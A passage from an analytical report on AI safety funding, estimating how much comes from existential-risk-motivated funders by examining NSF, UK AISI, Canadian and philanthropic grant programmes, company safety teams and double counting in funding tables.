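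The exclusions fit an existential-risk motive less neatly. NSF ruled out proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Existential-risk researchers often worry that safety work will speed up AI in general. This exclusion only partly addresses that worry, since a project that improved safety directly could still qualify if it also made models more capable. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would probably have ruled out much of the adversarial robustness work that Open Philanthropy had funded at MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

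NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. Its partners could only observe, with access to unattributed reviews and summaries of the panels' discussions. Their employees could not take part in any proposal.

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, worth $10.9 million. According to NSF's summaries, the 11 projects fall roughly into three groups:

- Six concern robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems. A Princeton team, for example, was to build a supervisor that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary, and a University of Virginia team was to test driving software on rare but realistic situations.
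- Three develop general methods, such as detecting data unlike anything in a model's training.
- Two concern generative AI. A Harvard team was to seek mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and Illinois was to check the safety of what such systems produce.

Under the narrow topic rule, only the Harvard project could plausibly count, because its title includes the words "Near and Long Term", which suggests an interest in more advanced systems. The topic share of the first round is therefore either zero or 9% of projects. If the topic list included robustness, the share would be close to 100%.

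There is little direct evidence about the researchers' motives. For *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Mallon (2023) interviewed Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania, who planned to test his methods on a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. Matni wanted to know which data a system learns most about safety from. For example, a robot learns little from walking on flat ground but a lot from slipping on a patch of oil. He hoped to turn methods that engineers now improvise into something anyone could apply at the push of a button. Nothing in the interview suggests that he was thinking about extinction, though the subject might not have come up in a university news article. Without other evidence, his project should not count under the motive rule.

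### Whether existential-risk money drew NSF in

Under the funder rule, Open Philanthropy's $5 million counts towards the existential-risk share and NSF's $15 million does not, so the share of the planned programme is 25%. The split of the $10.9 million first round is less certain. If the partners paid in the same proportion as for the whole programme, Open Philanthropy supplied about $2.7 million. If NSF spent the donated money first, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million, or 46%.

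The year of negotiation suggests that Open Philanthropy, or researchers close to it, persuaded NSF to run a programme that it would not otherwise have run. If so, the existential-risk donors were partly responsible for the $15 million that NSF contributed, even though the money was not theirs.

NSF had plenty of money and reasons to fund AI safety that didn't depend on a concern about extinction. According to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, the agency spent over $800 million on AI in the 2023 financial year, and trustworthy AI was one of four main areas. The first safety awards equal about 1.4% of that sum. GovCIO Media describes the aim as bringing civil engineering's culture of safety to software, and NSF cited the use of AI in healthcare, commerce and transport.

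The programme probably exists because of Open Philanthropy, but most of the research in it might have happened anyway. Several of the winning teams work on problems that engineers would recognise without reference to AI safety, and they could plausibly have won NSF money for similar work under another heading. If so, the programme partly relabelled existing research as AI safety, which lowers the measured existential-risk share without adding much work to the field. Comparing the teams' earlier grants with these ones would test this.

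The case also shows that an existential-risk funder can reduce its own share of funding by bringing in other money. If Open Philanthropy had given $5 million directly to the same universities, all of it would have counted as existential-risk funding. Because it brought in another $15 million, its share of the combined sum fell to 25%. That is the figure to use when estimating how much of the field's money comes from existential-risk funders, but an assessment of whether those funders lost influence should also record that they helped to start the programme.

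Open Philanthropy did, however, give up control over which projects were funded. Its money went into a pool from which NSF chose mostly work that does not meet the narrow topic rule. Adding the full $5 million to a total for existential-risk research, rather than existential-risk funding, would therefore overstate that research. The arrangement does not amount to displacement, though, because Open Philanthropy agreed to it and might not otherwise have spent the money on agent foundations or deception.

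### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with initial funding of over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

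UK AISI's research agenda is much closer to existential risk than NSF's. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute sets applicants two challenges. The first, which researchers call control, is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them. The second, alignment in the usual sense, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on an effective altruism forum, called the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad because it included information theory, game theory and cognitive science.

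UK AISI deliberately looked beyond existing alignment researchers, and its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people from fields where researchers might never have considered alignment. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The winners came from eight countries, and the fund had grown to £27 million by the time they were announced in February 2026.

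The £27 million averages £450,000 per project if the institute spends it all on these grants. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, it is about $36 million, nearly as much as 80,000 Hours' rough estimate for the whole field in 2019.

UK AISI described three of the winning projects, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) described four Canadian ones. These descriptions allow a rough test of the narrow topic rule.

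| Project | Subject | Narrow topic rule |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit | An AI system designed to have little agency, which reduces the risk of deception | Yes |
| Yale and MIT economists | Rules and incentives for controlling advanced AI | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Game-theoretic guarantees against misaligned behaviour among many AI agents | Yes |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Whether further training can correct models that resist it | Yes |
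| Stanford researchers | A training method whose results are easier to predict and steer | Arguable |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to find | Arguable |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | No |

Between four and six of the seven qualify (57% to 86%), compared with at most one of the 11 NSF projects. UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of its portfolio, so they are not a random sample. The institute has published the full list, so one person could classify all 60 in a few days.

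The motive share could be much lower than the topic share. Bengio signed the statement on extinction, which is good evidence that concern about extinction motivates LawZero. The Yale and MIT team, led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the economics of rules and information. Its members may be motivated by worry about extinction or by an interesting new use for their theory, and their project summary is consistent with either.

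### Who pays for the Alignment Project

UK AISI lists 16 backers of the project, itself included, but only a few of their contributions are public.

| Type | Backers | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | UK AISI; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | No separate sums |
| Canadian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Up to C$1 million between them |
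| Australian government | Australian AI Safety Institute | None |
| Companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| | Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits |
| | Anthropic; Microsoft | None |
| Foundations and charitable funds | Schmidt Sciences; Renaissance Philanthropy; Halcyon Futures; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | None |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures | None |

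OpenAI's contribution and the Canadian money come to a little over £6 million, which leaves about £21 million unexplained. Amazon's credits might account for up to £5 million of that, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the original £15 million as funds for distribution to projects, which suggests that the credits were extra. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also provided computing power. Estimates should keep credits separate from cash, because credits can cost a company much less to provide than their list price.

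According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant. Someone who found the same sum in both organisations' records could easily count it twice, although Renaissance Philanthropy may also have added money of its own.

The stated reasons for the project vary by speaker. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, warned at the launch that people might be unable to control very capable misaligned systems, with "profound global implications". Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, mentioned serious risks but also growth, public services and skilled jobs. When the first grants went out, his colleague Kanishka Narayan presented alignment research as a way to overcome distrust, which he called one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international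 coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The application guidance is better evidence than any of these quotations because it governed what the institute would fund. In it, UK AISI warned that future systems could operate in ways that people cannot fully understand or control, with "profound implications for global safety and security". This is closer to an existential-risk motive than anything in NSF's call, but it does not establish one. A national-security official could use the same words about an AI system that disabled a power grid, which would be a disaster but would not permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

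The project's advisers lean further towards existential risk. They include Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. But the advisory board also includes a psychologist and theoretical computer scientists. It guides the direction of research, while reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals.

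The result under the funder rule therefore depends on how directly a funder must refer to existential risk:

- If it must do so in its reasons for this project, none of the £27 million clearly qualifies on the published evidence.
- If earlier warnings count, OpenAI's £5.6 million qualifies, which makes the share 21%. OpenAI called the problem of alignment "of unprecedented importance" when it announced the grant, but did not mention extinction as it had in 2023.
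- If concern about losing control of advanced AI is enough, nearly all the money could qualify.

The governments' money is best left out of the existential-risk share in a main estimate and included in a high one. The governments' published reasons for funding the work don't meet the definition, and a government that values alignment for its effect on adoption might stop funding it if users came to trust AI anyway. The smaller backers need checking individually. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, could be an existential-risk funder, but its name alone isn't enough to tell.

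Companies may have had some influence over which projects were chosen, but less than their place among the backers might suggest. UK AISI allowed each funder to score full applications by its own criteria. OpenAI said it did not influence the selection, which is compatible with this rule because OpenAI joined after the process had begun and may not have used the option. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, so OpenAI's statement doesn't cover them.

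### Other British programmes

UK AISI's other grants deal more with misuse and AI's effects on society. Its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, followed an announcement in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports total funding of £8.5 million, including £4 million for a first phase of around 20 projects. UKRI's engineering council and innovation agency were partners in the scheme.

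UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* justified the scheme by arguing that risks depend on the model itself and on the systems and infrastructure around it, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. This money belongs with other AI safety funding unless there is reason to reclassify particular projects.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. UK AISI's *Grants* lists cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards among the institute's concerns, but gives no total budget. Some of these grants would count under a topic rule that includes catastrophic misuse, but few would count under the narrow rule. UK AISI has run at least three grant schemes with different aims in about two years, so a single label for the whole institute would misclassify some of its money.

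Grants are also only part of the institute's spending. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their salaries and computing costs do not appear in lists of grants. An estimator who counts the cost of company safety teams should count these costs too, or leave out both. But adding the institute's whole budget to its grants would double-count the grants that the budget pays for, which is presumably many of them.

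ARIA funds ambitious research that other agencies might avoid, and runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. In the UK government's launch announcement, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, linked the programme to a "mathematically rigorous understanding" of advanced AI and assurances about its behaviour. She expected alignment problems to "define the next decade of AI adoption", which is a reason to fund the work whether or not one fears extinction. The announcement gives no sum for Safeguarded AI, so an estimator would need ARIA's award records. ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call, so its total spending overlaps with theirs.

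### Canada and Australia

The Canadian contribution to the Alignment Project is unusually easy to trace. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would provide up to C$1 million through CIFAR, solely for research in Canada. The four projects in the table above each receive C$165,000 for one year, a total of C$660,000. Brooks adds that a second year is possible, but extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the original commitment.

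CIFAR's wider programme for the Canadian institute has a different emphasis. Its 2025 projects included a system for detecting coordinated disinformation, safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and a study of the reliability of 11 leading models (CIFAR, *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada*, 2026). *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports another eight projects, on how AI and society interact, so these eight received at least as much money as the alignment grants.

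Canadian officials gave reasons similar to those of British ministers. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said the alignment projects would serve the public good and build "long-term economic resilience". Under the funder rule, all this money counts as other AI safety funding. Under the narrow topic rule, two or three of the four alignment projects would count, but none of the three examples from 2025 would.

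Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project while the institute was still being set up. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute in May as "currently being established", three months after the British government had named it as a backer. Australia has not published its contribution, so its backing is evidence of political support but adds no known sum to the total.

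### How long public money lasts

Both large programmes started with the prospect of more than one round, but neither has secured a long-term place in public spending.

| Programme | Sum | Length of grants | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned; $10.9 million in the first awards | Up to three or four years, depending on size | NSF has archived the call |
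| Alignment Project | £27 million | Usually 6 to 24 months | Similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
| Canadian alignment grants | Up to C$1 million | One year | Second year possible |

NSF set only two deadlines for the programme, in May 2023 and January 2024, and now labels the programme's page "Archived". But a commercial grants website's copy of an NSF award record describes a driving-safety project, funded under the partnership with Open Philanthropy, that runs until July 2027. Counting active projects would therefore make the programme seem to be still running years after it stopped taking applications.

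The $20 million total also needs checking, because NSF's announcement of October 2023 accounts for $10.9 million and the rest was subject to the availability of funds. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the programme's initials, so a search for those letters in its award database should find most of the second round.

In February 2026 the UK government said that the Alignment Project would open a second round in the summer, and in March the project's website still listed the round as expected. By mid-August UK AISI had replaced that notice with a statement that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason in the notice and may be redesigning its grants rather than cutting them, so it would be premature to conclude that British alignment funding has ended. But the February announcement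 is not a sound basis for including another £27 million in a forecast for 2027.

Short grants make the problem worse. UK AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last only 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. That may be long enough for an experiment, but it makes it hard to hire someone or start a research group. The NSF projects last longer, but their teams also need to find new money to continue afterwards.

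Annual shares can swing sharply as a result. Suppose existential-risk funders give $100 million every year and a government makes a single award of $50 million. If the whole award is counted in the year it is made, the existential-risk share falls to 67% that year and returns to 100% the next. If the award is spread over two years, the share is 80% in both, although total funding over the two years is the same. Anyone estimating the share should therefore say how much of any fall comes from programmes that have no confirmed successor.

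A temporary grant can still have a lasting effect if it persuades people to stay in the field. An economist who comes to see loss of control as urgent may keep working on it with other money, while a roboticist who applied because NSF was offering grants may return to an earlier subject. Surveys or publication records from a year or two after the grants end would be much better evidence of a lasting effect than the number of applicants.

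## Calculating the existential-risk share of funding

The most useful single-year breakdown of AI safety grants is McAleese's table for 2024, which accompanies the last update of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The grants in the table total $111.2 million.

| Source | 2024 | Starting classification |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | Existential-risk funder |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | Existential-risk funder |
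| Future of Life Institute | $5 million | Existential-risk funder |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | Existential-risk funder |
| Manifund, an online platform for small grants | $1.5 million | Existential-risk funder |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10 million | New entrant |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | New entrant |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million | New entrant |
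| Other | $1 million | Unclassified |

The five existential-risk funders gave $87.3 million, or 79% of the total, and the three new programmes gave the other $22.9 million, or 21%. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the total, so an error in its row matters more than an error in any other row.

Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the planned NSF programme, and counting that quarter as existential-risk funding raises the existential-risk share to 81%. Counting the Fast Grants as existential-risk funding, because OpenAI had earlier warned of extinction, gives 87%, or 83% if Eric Schmidt paid half and his half is excluded. Jaan Tallinn's part of the AI Safety Fund is unpublished, but it can barely change the share because the whole row is less than 3% of the total.

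### Company safety teams

AI companies also pay for safety research by employing researchers, and they don't publish the cost. McAleese estimated it for four companies by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover payroll taxes, insurance, offices and computing. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two non-profits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

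| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| Conjecture, a start-up | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

His estimate for all four is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This range is narrower than the sum of the separate ranges, about $12 million to $73 million, because the four companies are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

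Adding $32 million of company money to the 2024 table brings the total to $143.2 million. The existential-risk share is then 61% if none of the company money counts as existential-risk funding and 83% if all of it does. At the top of McAleese's range, these shares are 53% and 86%. The result therefore depends more on the motives of the companies' staff than on anything in the grants table.

McAleese's $32 million estimate is probably too low for 2024. He made it in 2023, when he estimated that Anthropic had 164 employees, and did not change it in his later update. He puts the median salary at Anthropic at $360,000, so by his own rule a researcher there would cost $720,000, not $600,000. He also expects companies to spend much more on computing than non-profits do. Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit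 on one transatlantic flight. At $600,000 each, 300 passengers would cost $180 million a year, more than five times McAleese's figure.

Most of the company safety teams already existed before 2023, including those at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the totals for earlier years should include company spending too. Comparing a 2022 figure that excludes this spending with a 2024 figure that includes it would show a large fall in the existential-risk share caused only by the change of method.

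### Government institutes and universities

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became UK AISI. It did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over five years, it comes to about $25 million a year, and adding that to McAleese's table lowers the existential-risk share from 79% to 64%. Counting it all in one year would lower the share to 37%. Neither figure is quite right, because the taskforce's remit included communication, international coordination and regulation as well as research.

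Funding for university research is even harder to estimate. McAleese's best guess of $1 million a year from outside effective altruism would barely change the result, while his upper bound of $64 million would cut the existential-risk share to 50%. He chose a low figure because he believes that existential-risk donors pay for most of the academic groups he lists. But he also cites an argument that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does, even after heavily discounting work only loosely connected to advanced AI. If the academic contribution equals the existential-risk funders' $87.3 million, the share is 44%.

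Discounting means counting only a fraction of each dollar, according to how relevant the work is. NSF alone spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. Counting 1% of that as AI safety adds $10 million to the total and makes the existential-risk share 72%, while counting 5% adds $50 million and makes it 54%. Nobody has measured the right fraction, and small changes in it can affect the share more than every new programme in the table.

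Discounting also mixes two rules, counting some projects by topic and others by funder. An academic robustness project might count at a tenth of its cost because of its topic, while a similar project with an Open Philanthropy grant counts in full. This inflates the existential-risk share. An estimator who discounts university work by topic should discount the existential-risk funders' grants the same way.

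| Change to the 2024 table | Existential-risk money | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $87.3 million | $111.2 million | 79% |
| Quarter of NSF row credited to Open Philanthropy | $89.8 million | $111.2 million | 81% |
| Fast Grants reclassified | $97.2 million | $111.2 million | 87% |
| Company teams added, none counting | $87.3 million | $143.2 million | 61% |
| Company teams added, all counting | $119.3 million | $143.2 million | 83% |
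| British taskforce added over five years | $87.3 million | $136.2 million | 64% |
| University work added, best guess | $87.3 million | $112.2 million | 78% |
| University work added, upper bound | $87.3 million | $175.2 million | 50% |

With all three additions and the best guess for universities, the existential-risk share is 52% if company teams don't count and 71% if they do. With the upper bound for universities, the two figures are 38% and 51%.

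### Why the 2024 table favours a high share

McAleese aimed to count research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. He focused on effective altruism's funds and the leading AI companies, and excluded work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and the labour market. He systematically searched the existential-risk funders' databases but added other funders only when they announced something that seemed relevant. No one has searched the records of the world's science agencies in the same way, so the 79% is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate for AI safety in the broad sense.

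However, the table also misses a lot of existential-risk money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, while McAleese found $63.6 million under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The gap of $104 million is more than four times what all three new programmes gave. Some of it may come from grants that were not public or were added to the database after he had finished. He may also have defined AI safety more narrowly. Money from other donors could explain part of the gap too, since Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year it began to support funders other than Good Ventures at scale.

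Replacing McAleese's figure with Coefficient's own raises the share of grants from 79% to 89%. An estimate for 2024 should give both percentages, because Coefficient's figure is probably more complete but outsiders can't check it grant by grant.

### Money counted twice and money not yet spent

Funders often give to other funders. To avoid double counting in his table, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's row. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of 11 funders, still contains some overlaps. Its compiler warns that Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, and that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

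Double counting among existential-risk funders makes their share look larger. If $10 million in the 2024 table were counted twice, the true share would be 76% instead of 79%. Counting each dollar where it reaches a research group and tracing it back to the original donor avoids this error.

Grantees' announcements cause a similar problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to a research non-profit for 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding the $30 million to those funders' totals would count most of it twice. But the announcement is still useful because it shows that Schmidt Sciences has supported at least one safety organisation outside the 27 awards usually cited for it.

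The date matters as much as the donor. Money can enter an estimate when a funder announces a budget, when it awards a grant, or when the recipient gets paid, and the three amounts can be very different:

- In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund recommends $34.33 million. It had already paid out $6.15 million of this. Another $9.71 million consisted of matching pledges, which organisations receive only if they raise money from other donors.
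- Coefficient announced a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. In Epoch AI's *Support us*, the largest recent grant from Coefficient is $22.7 million, in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the renewal, so it is probably the first year's instalment.
- Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, while Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant. These are probably the same money, but someone who found both might record $106 million.
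- OpenAI's non-profit paid out about $7.6 million for all purposes in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). McAleese's table has $9.9 million that year for the Fast Grants alone.

The last example doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to pay, because its commercial arm may have covered some grants or the payments may have run into 2025. The tax filing does include a $950,000 superalignment grant to Berkeley. It lists $1 million for the AI Safety Fund as well, so OpenAI's total giving and the fund's total also overlap.

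### From 2022 to 2024

In McAleese's figures, funding from the established existential-risk funders did not grow between 2022 and 2024. The 2022 column comes from an older version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million | $13.2 million |
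| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | Closed | Closed |
| **Total** | **$117 million** | **$80 million** | **$81 million** |

Without FTX, the total went from $85 million to $81 million. Funding from the new programmes grew from nothing to $10 million in 2023, all of it from NSF, and to $22.9 million in 2024. The funders in this table therefore provided 100% of the two groups' combined funding in 2022, 89% in 2023 and 78% in 2024.

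This is the clearest evidence of dilution in the funding data, but it depends heavily on Open Philanthropy's row. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is more than twice McAleese's for 2022. Without a 2022 total from Coefficient on the same basis, it is unclear whether the trend is really flat or only looks flat because grants are missing from the later years. The 100% figure is also partly an assumption, since McAleese lists no comparable newcomers before 2023.

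### Rebuilding the table for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient's commitments more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, reaching $351 million, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The two main reasons it gives are that advanced AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to expand before a possible wave of new donations.

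A single grant can change the balance quickly. Coefficient, an existential-risk funder, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving had been chief scientist of UK AISI, a government institute, when it launched the Alignment Project, a pooled fund worth about $36 million. The grant to Resolution is more than four times that amount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also grew. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 recommended organisations by their recent work and estimated that AI received $29.4 million (range $28.2 million to $30.6 million). That is 2.2 times McAleese's figure for 2024, though the comparison is rough because different people decided what counted as AI. The fund's spending on all causes grew by a factor of 1.7, from $19.86 million in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*,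 to $34.33 million in 2025.

In the rebuilt table, Coefficient's figures come from Coefficient itself, and most of the other funders' figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The 2025 figure for Schmidt Sciences includes about $6 million for its second round. The British figure for 2025 is based on the assumption that UK AISI awarded the first £4 million of Systemic Safety Grants that year.

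| Funder, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Under 30 | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI part | 13 | 29 | 26 |
| Manifund and Long-Term Future Fund | 5.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | Not known | Not known |
| **Existential-risk funders** | **222** | **449** | **1,385** |
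| Macroscopic and AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (undecided) | Not known | 40 | 110 |
| NSF programme and Fast Grants | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3 | 5 | Not known |
| Schmidt Sciences | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| British government programmes | 0 | 5 | 36 |
| Multi-agent call | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| **Existential-risk share** | **91%** | **87–95%** | **76–83%** |

The ranges depend on how the undecided funders are classified. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, supports work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced systems, and may be as concerned with suffering as with survival. Longview advises wealthy donors, whose reasons for giving may differ from Longview's. Moving Longview's $350 million out of the existential-risk group would reduce the low figure for 2026 from 76% to 57%.

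Existential-risk funders grew faster than the entrants in 2025. Those with figures for both years roughly doubled their giving, from $217 million to $449 million, while the other identified programmes grew by about 14%, from $23 million to $26 million. In 2026, which group grows faster depends on whether the OpenAI Foundation is counted. Without it, the other programmes grow to $66 million, about 2.5 times their 2025 total, while existential-risk funders roughly triple theirs, and the existential-risk share is 89% to 96%. With the foundation included, the other programmes grow twelvefold.

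The foundation's $250 million is the least reliable number in the table. The foundation plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and had announced $130 million in grants when the bulletin appeared. The bulletin's estimate is a quarter of the planned total, which would fit an even split among four causes, but its compiler doesn't explain the calculation. The relevant cause, AI resilience, also includes natural pandemics and the safety of young users. Until the foundation lists its safety grants, 89% to 96% is the better estimate of the existential-risk share of grants, though the share could fall to 76% if the foundation keeps its promises.

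The expected figures for other funders are uncertain too. The bulletin's compiler doubled Longview's growth in the first half of 2026 to get a full-year figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $26 million is based on the assumptions that it gives $30 million, the middle of its announced range, and that 86% goes to AI, as in 2025. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigns $10 million to $20 million of the round to its main track.

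Coefficient's total consists of commitments, many of which will take years to spend. If it spread each year's commitments evenly over three years, it would spend about $506 million in 2026 from the last three years' commitments. If every other funder also spent its money immediately, the low figure for the existential-risk share in 2026 would fall from 76% to 68%.

Including spending on company safety teams could lower the share further. Adding the illustrative $180 million to 2025 gives a share of 65% if none of that money counts as existential-risk funding and 91% if all of it does. Both figures exclude the undecided funders from the existential-risk share. The bulletin has the same bias as McAleese's table, since its readers are people looking for money or jobs within the existing AI safety community. A science agency that funds robustness research under another name is unlikely to appear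 in it.

Much of the growth also depends on the value of AI companies. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety money depends on two companies going public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked in October how exposed the field was to a crash. Anthropic had gone public by the time he published his questions in late November. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the AI company employees who may become donors, have large investments in AI. If share prices collapsed, existential-risk funding could shrink while government grants continued. The existential-risk share would then fall suddenly for reasons unrelated to newcomers, as it did when FTX went bankrupt.

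### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is Coefficient's main funder. In 2024, while its total giving grew, it announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area.

It did not publish a list. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, gives his own categories for the AI work it dropped:

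- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as whether AI systems can be sentient
- the rationality community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning, including MIRI and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong
- outreach to high-school students

Todd adds that most work on agent foundations fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar, which reflects judgements about particular grants rather than a withdrawal from the field. He guesses that organisations in the affected categories had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic AI safety money, and that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round.

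The scope of the political category is disputed. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, but denied that it avoided everything even slightly to the right. Good Ventures later became willing to consider a wider range of such work and reopened funding for research on digital minds. In the meantime, some groups had lost money. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* believed that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had lost significant funding for its digital sentience work and had not secured a long-term replacement.

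Good Ventures said it made these withdrawals because it had spread its leaders' attention over too many causes, and it hoped other donors would take over some of the work, so this was not displacement by newcomers. The withdrawals also had little effect on the funder share. Adding back ten per cent of Open Philanthropy's row in the 2024 table, or $6.4 million, would raise the share by only about one percentage point.

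The effect on particular kinds of research could be larger, because MIRI and agent foundations were central to the field before 2023 and had few other large donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund filled part of the gap in 2025, recommending $1.6 million for MIRI, $1.3 million for Lightcone, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, and smaller grants for agent foundations. But $1.39 million of the MIRI grant was a matching pledge, so MIRI had to find other donors before it could receive that money.

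## Counting researchers and establishing their motives

The usual headcount for AI safety comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimates that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. One FTE is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job. Technical research grew from 300 to 600 FTEs, while policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

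To get these numbers, McAleese listed the AI safety organisations he could find, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He calls the resulting figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

### How fast the headcount grew

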